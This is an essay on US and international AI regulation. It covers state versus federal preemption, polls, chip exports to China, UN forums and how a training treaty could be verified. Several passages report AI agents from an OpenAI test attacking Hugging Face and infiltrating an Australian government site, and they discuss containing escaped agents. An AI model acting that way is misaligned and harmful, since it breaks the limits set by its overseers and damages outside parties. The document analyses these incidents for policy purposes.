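Matt Schruers, who runs the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), argued for a single standard at the same debate. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports his warning that states could define AI products differently and that small firms might withdraw from states where compliance is too hard. He also pointed to online safety laws that require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal information they can use to do so.

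CCIA's estimate that preemption would save the federal government $600 billion is less persuasive. Most of the saving is extra tax revenue, so the estimate depends on the assumptions that overriding state laws would make companies adopt AI much faster and that adoption would make them much more productive. If the extra revenue were a tenth as large, the total saving would be about $95 billion. There is some reason to doubt the second assumption, since AI has increased how much code software developers write far more than how much software they release.

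A better argument for federal authority is that developers generally release the same model in every state. If California forced a change to a model, people in Texas would get the changed model without having voted for anyone who made the rule. An engineered virus would also spread across state borders. Even Fiefia, who opposes broad preemption, thinks the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who wrote a draft statute for a national standard, argues that a patchwork of state rules "fragments safety practices". Different reporting rules, for example, could take up a security team's time when it should be containing an escaped agent.

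The states' record on frontier models is better than the word "patchwork" implies. The three state laws closely match except for Illinois's audit requirement, and the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act borrowed from them. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus on safety frameworks that includes bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. This is close to the idea of states as "laboratories of democracy", and Congress would have had less to copy if it had imposed the moratorium in 2025.

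States can also respond when Congress does not. Fiefia objected to a three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI". The usual measure of progress, the length of task that models can complete, gives his objection some support. If that length doubles every four months, it grows about 500-fold in three years.

The nuclear precedent gives the industry's case some support, since Congress took reactor safety away from the states. But Congress gave the job to a federal agency with the power to license every plant. The FRONTIER Act would give the equivalent job for AI to an office that does not yet exist, under an administration that dislikes AI regulation. A reasonable compromise would be a federal ceiling on state rules that takes effect only after the new office has issued its own rules and licensed its first verifiers, and that lapses if the office stops doing its job. Companies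 would get the single standard they want, and they would have a reason to want the federal regulator to work.

### What the public wants

Most Americans say they are worried about AI and want the government to do more. AP reports a September 2026 poll on the speed of AI development by AP-NORC, its polling partnership with the University of Chicago. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center. Crowell & Moring cite an exit poll from the November elections, and Lau and colleagues attribute a similar finding to NBC.

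| Poll | View, as reported | Share who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | AI has been developing "too fast" | 64% |
| Annenberg, early 2026 | The government has done too little to regulate AI | 65% (77% of Democrats, 53% of Republicans) |
| Exit poll, November 2026 | AI and data centres were a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress | 56% |

The Annenberg result is the most useful for legislators because it is about regulation and even most Republicans agreed. The exit poll is harder to interpret because it combined AI with data centres, so a voter angry about electricity prices gave the same answer as one afraid of extinction. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, which suggests that local costs mattered a great deal. A voter who wanted less regulation could also have called AI a major factor.

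These results don't show whether people would prefer an audit, a licence or a ban, or whether they think a state or Congress should write the rules. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast might change their mind about a pause on hearing that China would not join it. Polls are good evidence that a politician can support regulation without losing many votes, but they can't establish how dangerous AI is.

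### Whether national limits would help China

The most common objection to American limits is that Chinese companies would carry on and take the lead. The seriousness of this risk depends on whether a rule delays companies once or slows them continuously. If the United States were six months ahead, a rule that held back every release by two weeks while training continued would cut the lead by two weeks in total. A rule that slowed American progress by 10%, while China continued at its old pace, would erase the lead in five years, and a complete pause would erase it much sooner.

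The objection is therefore strong against a long pause by one country but weak against duties to publish a framework or report an incident. Selling advanced chips to China probably affects the race more than either duty would. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the US Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since halted shipments of its H200 chip to China. Still, the administration approved those sales, which weakens its position if it argues that an audit would lose the race.

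Since August 2023, China has required companies that offer the public generative AI capable of influencing opinion to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms with the government. Further rules on AI services that imitate human interaction took effect on 15 July 2026, and the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable humanlike custom agents as a result.

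China's AI rules are stricter than American law in some respects, but they mostly concern what users see. The 2023 measures exempt systems that a company doesn't offer to the public, so they would not have covered an internal test like the one from which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The rules show that the Chinese government is willing to burden its own AI companies, but they are weak evidence that it would hold back the country's most capable models for safety.

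In September 2026, after Trump met Xi Jinping, the United States and China agreed to talk about AI. Axios reported that the United States had announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which China called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. The channel is a modest step but could be valuable. If OpenAI's agents had attacked a Chinese ministry instead of Hugging Face, Beijing might have suspected the American government for the nine days it took OpenAI to recognise the agents as its own.

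The announcement did not limit what either country may build. By November the United States was tightening its chip controls. The Commerce Department issued a rule against Chinese developers renting restricted chips through data centres abroad, and members of Congress sought a permanent ban on selling China the most advanced chips. Such controls may preserve an American lead, but they give China less reason to trust a proposal to slow down together.

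### The United Nations and countries without leading developers

The UN General Assembly agreed in August 2025 to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Both can inform governments but cannot bind them. Altman and Amodei briefed the Security Council in September 2026, according to AP. The Council can make binding decisions, but the United States and China can each veto them. CSIS finds that international meetings have moved away from safety towards investment, adoption and national sovereignty.

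Most countries are exposed to AI models built by companies they can't license or tax. For example, the BBC reported that an OpenAI agent had infiltrated an Australian government website during a test that Australia could not have inspected in advance. Schwab and colleagues found that only 22% of the relevant provisions in the twenty jurisdictions they studied were in binding law. Outside the EU, none required developers to evaluate their models. Nearly all of the jurisdictions' testing bodies also lacked the power to act on what they found.

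These countries can still set conditions for selling to their citizens, but it is disputed whether this changes the models. In one argument, described by Schwab and colleagues, a developer can sell the same model everywhere and give European customers more paperwork. When the EU passed its data protection law, by contrast, firms had to rebuild their systems and then had little reason to keep a weaker version elsewhere. The opposing argument is that the EU's code of practice calls for safety measures in the model itself, and that making a different model for each market would cost too much. The opposing argument seems stronger for safeguards that developers build in during training, while the first seems stronger for reporting requirements.

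Countries could instead regulate how people use AI. The analyst Anton Leicht, whom Schwab and colleagues cite, thinks this is more realistic because the United States will not accept foreign control over its developers. A country can keep AI agents away from its power grid without anyone's permission. But such rules can't prevent a laboratory in another country from losing control of a model, so protection from that danger depends on the countries where the laboratories are.

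### What a treaty would have to verify

A treaty that limited AI training would need inspectors to check that no country was training a model above the agreed limit, that declared data centres were being used as their owners claimed, and that nobody had a large undeclared one. If the treaty also required safeguards, inspectors would need to test the finished models.

Computing hardware is the usual starting point because it is the easiest part to find. A person can carry a trained model or a new algorithm on a small drive. Advanced chips are physical objects that a handful of companies make, and a frontier training run needs a great many of them. An H200 performs roughly 10^15 operations a second at the precision commonly used in training. If a company gets 40% of that in practice, the time it needs is

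days = operations / (chips × 4 × 10^14 × 86,400)

where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, the American legal threshold, this gives:

| Chips | Time to train |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 289 days |
| 30,000 | 96 days |
| 100,000 | 29 days |

A thousand smuggled chips would be little use for a training run this size, while 100,000 would draw well over 100 megawatts, which is hard to hide. But yearly inspections would be far too infrequent to catch a run that takes a month. The limit would also have to fall as algorithms improved. If the computing needed for a given ability halved every year, then in three years 10,000 chips could reach today's level in 36 days.

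In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check what chips have been used for. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was training. The developer would keep a record of the training run, and inspectors would repeat small parts of the run to see whether the record matched the snapshots. They would also track who bought the chips, so that nobody could secretly stockpile them.

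The United States already has difficulty tracking the chips its companies design. American agents spent months investigating whether Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, had smuggled restricted chips to China, and the Commerce Department added it to a trade blacklist only in November 2026. Nvidia now says it will require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are. A treaty would need similar checks in China and the United States, including at military sites, where neither government would welcome foreign inspectors. Checks that repeat parts of a training run could also expose a company's methods.

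Counting chips does not show how people use an existing model, and a cap on training would not have prevented an attack by agents that were already trained. The two governments could start with easier commitments, such as reporting escapes and comparing safety tests, so that each can learn whether the other keeps its word before giving up anything important.

If one government cheated, the penalty would probably be that the other resumed development, since either could veto a punishment by the Security Council. That threat deters cheating only if inspectors discover the breach while the other side can still catch up, and faster progress in AI would leave them less time to do so.
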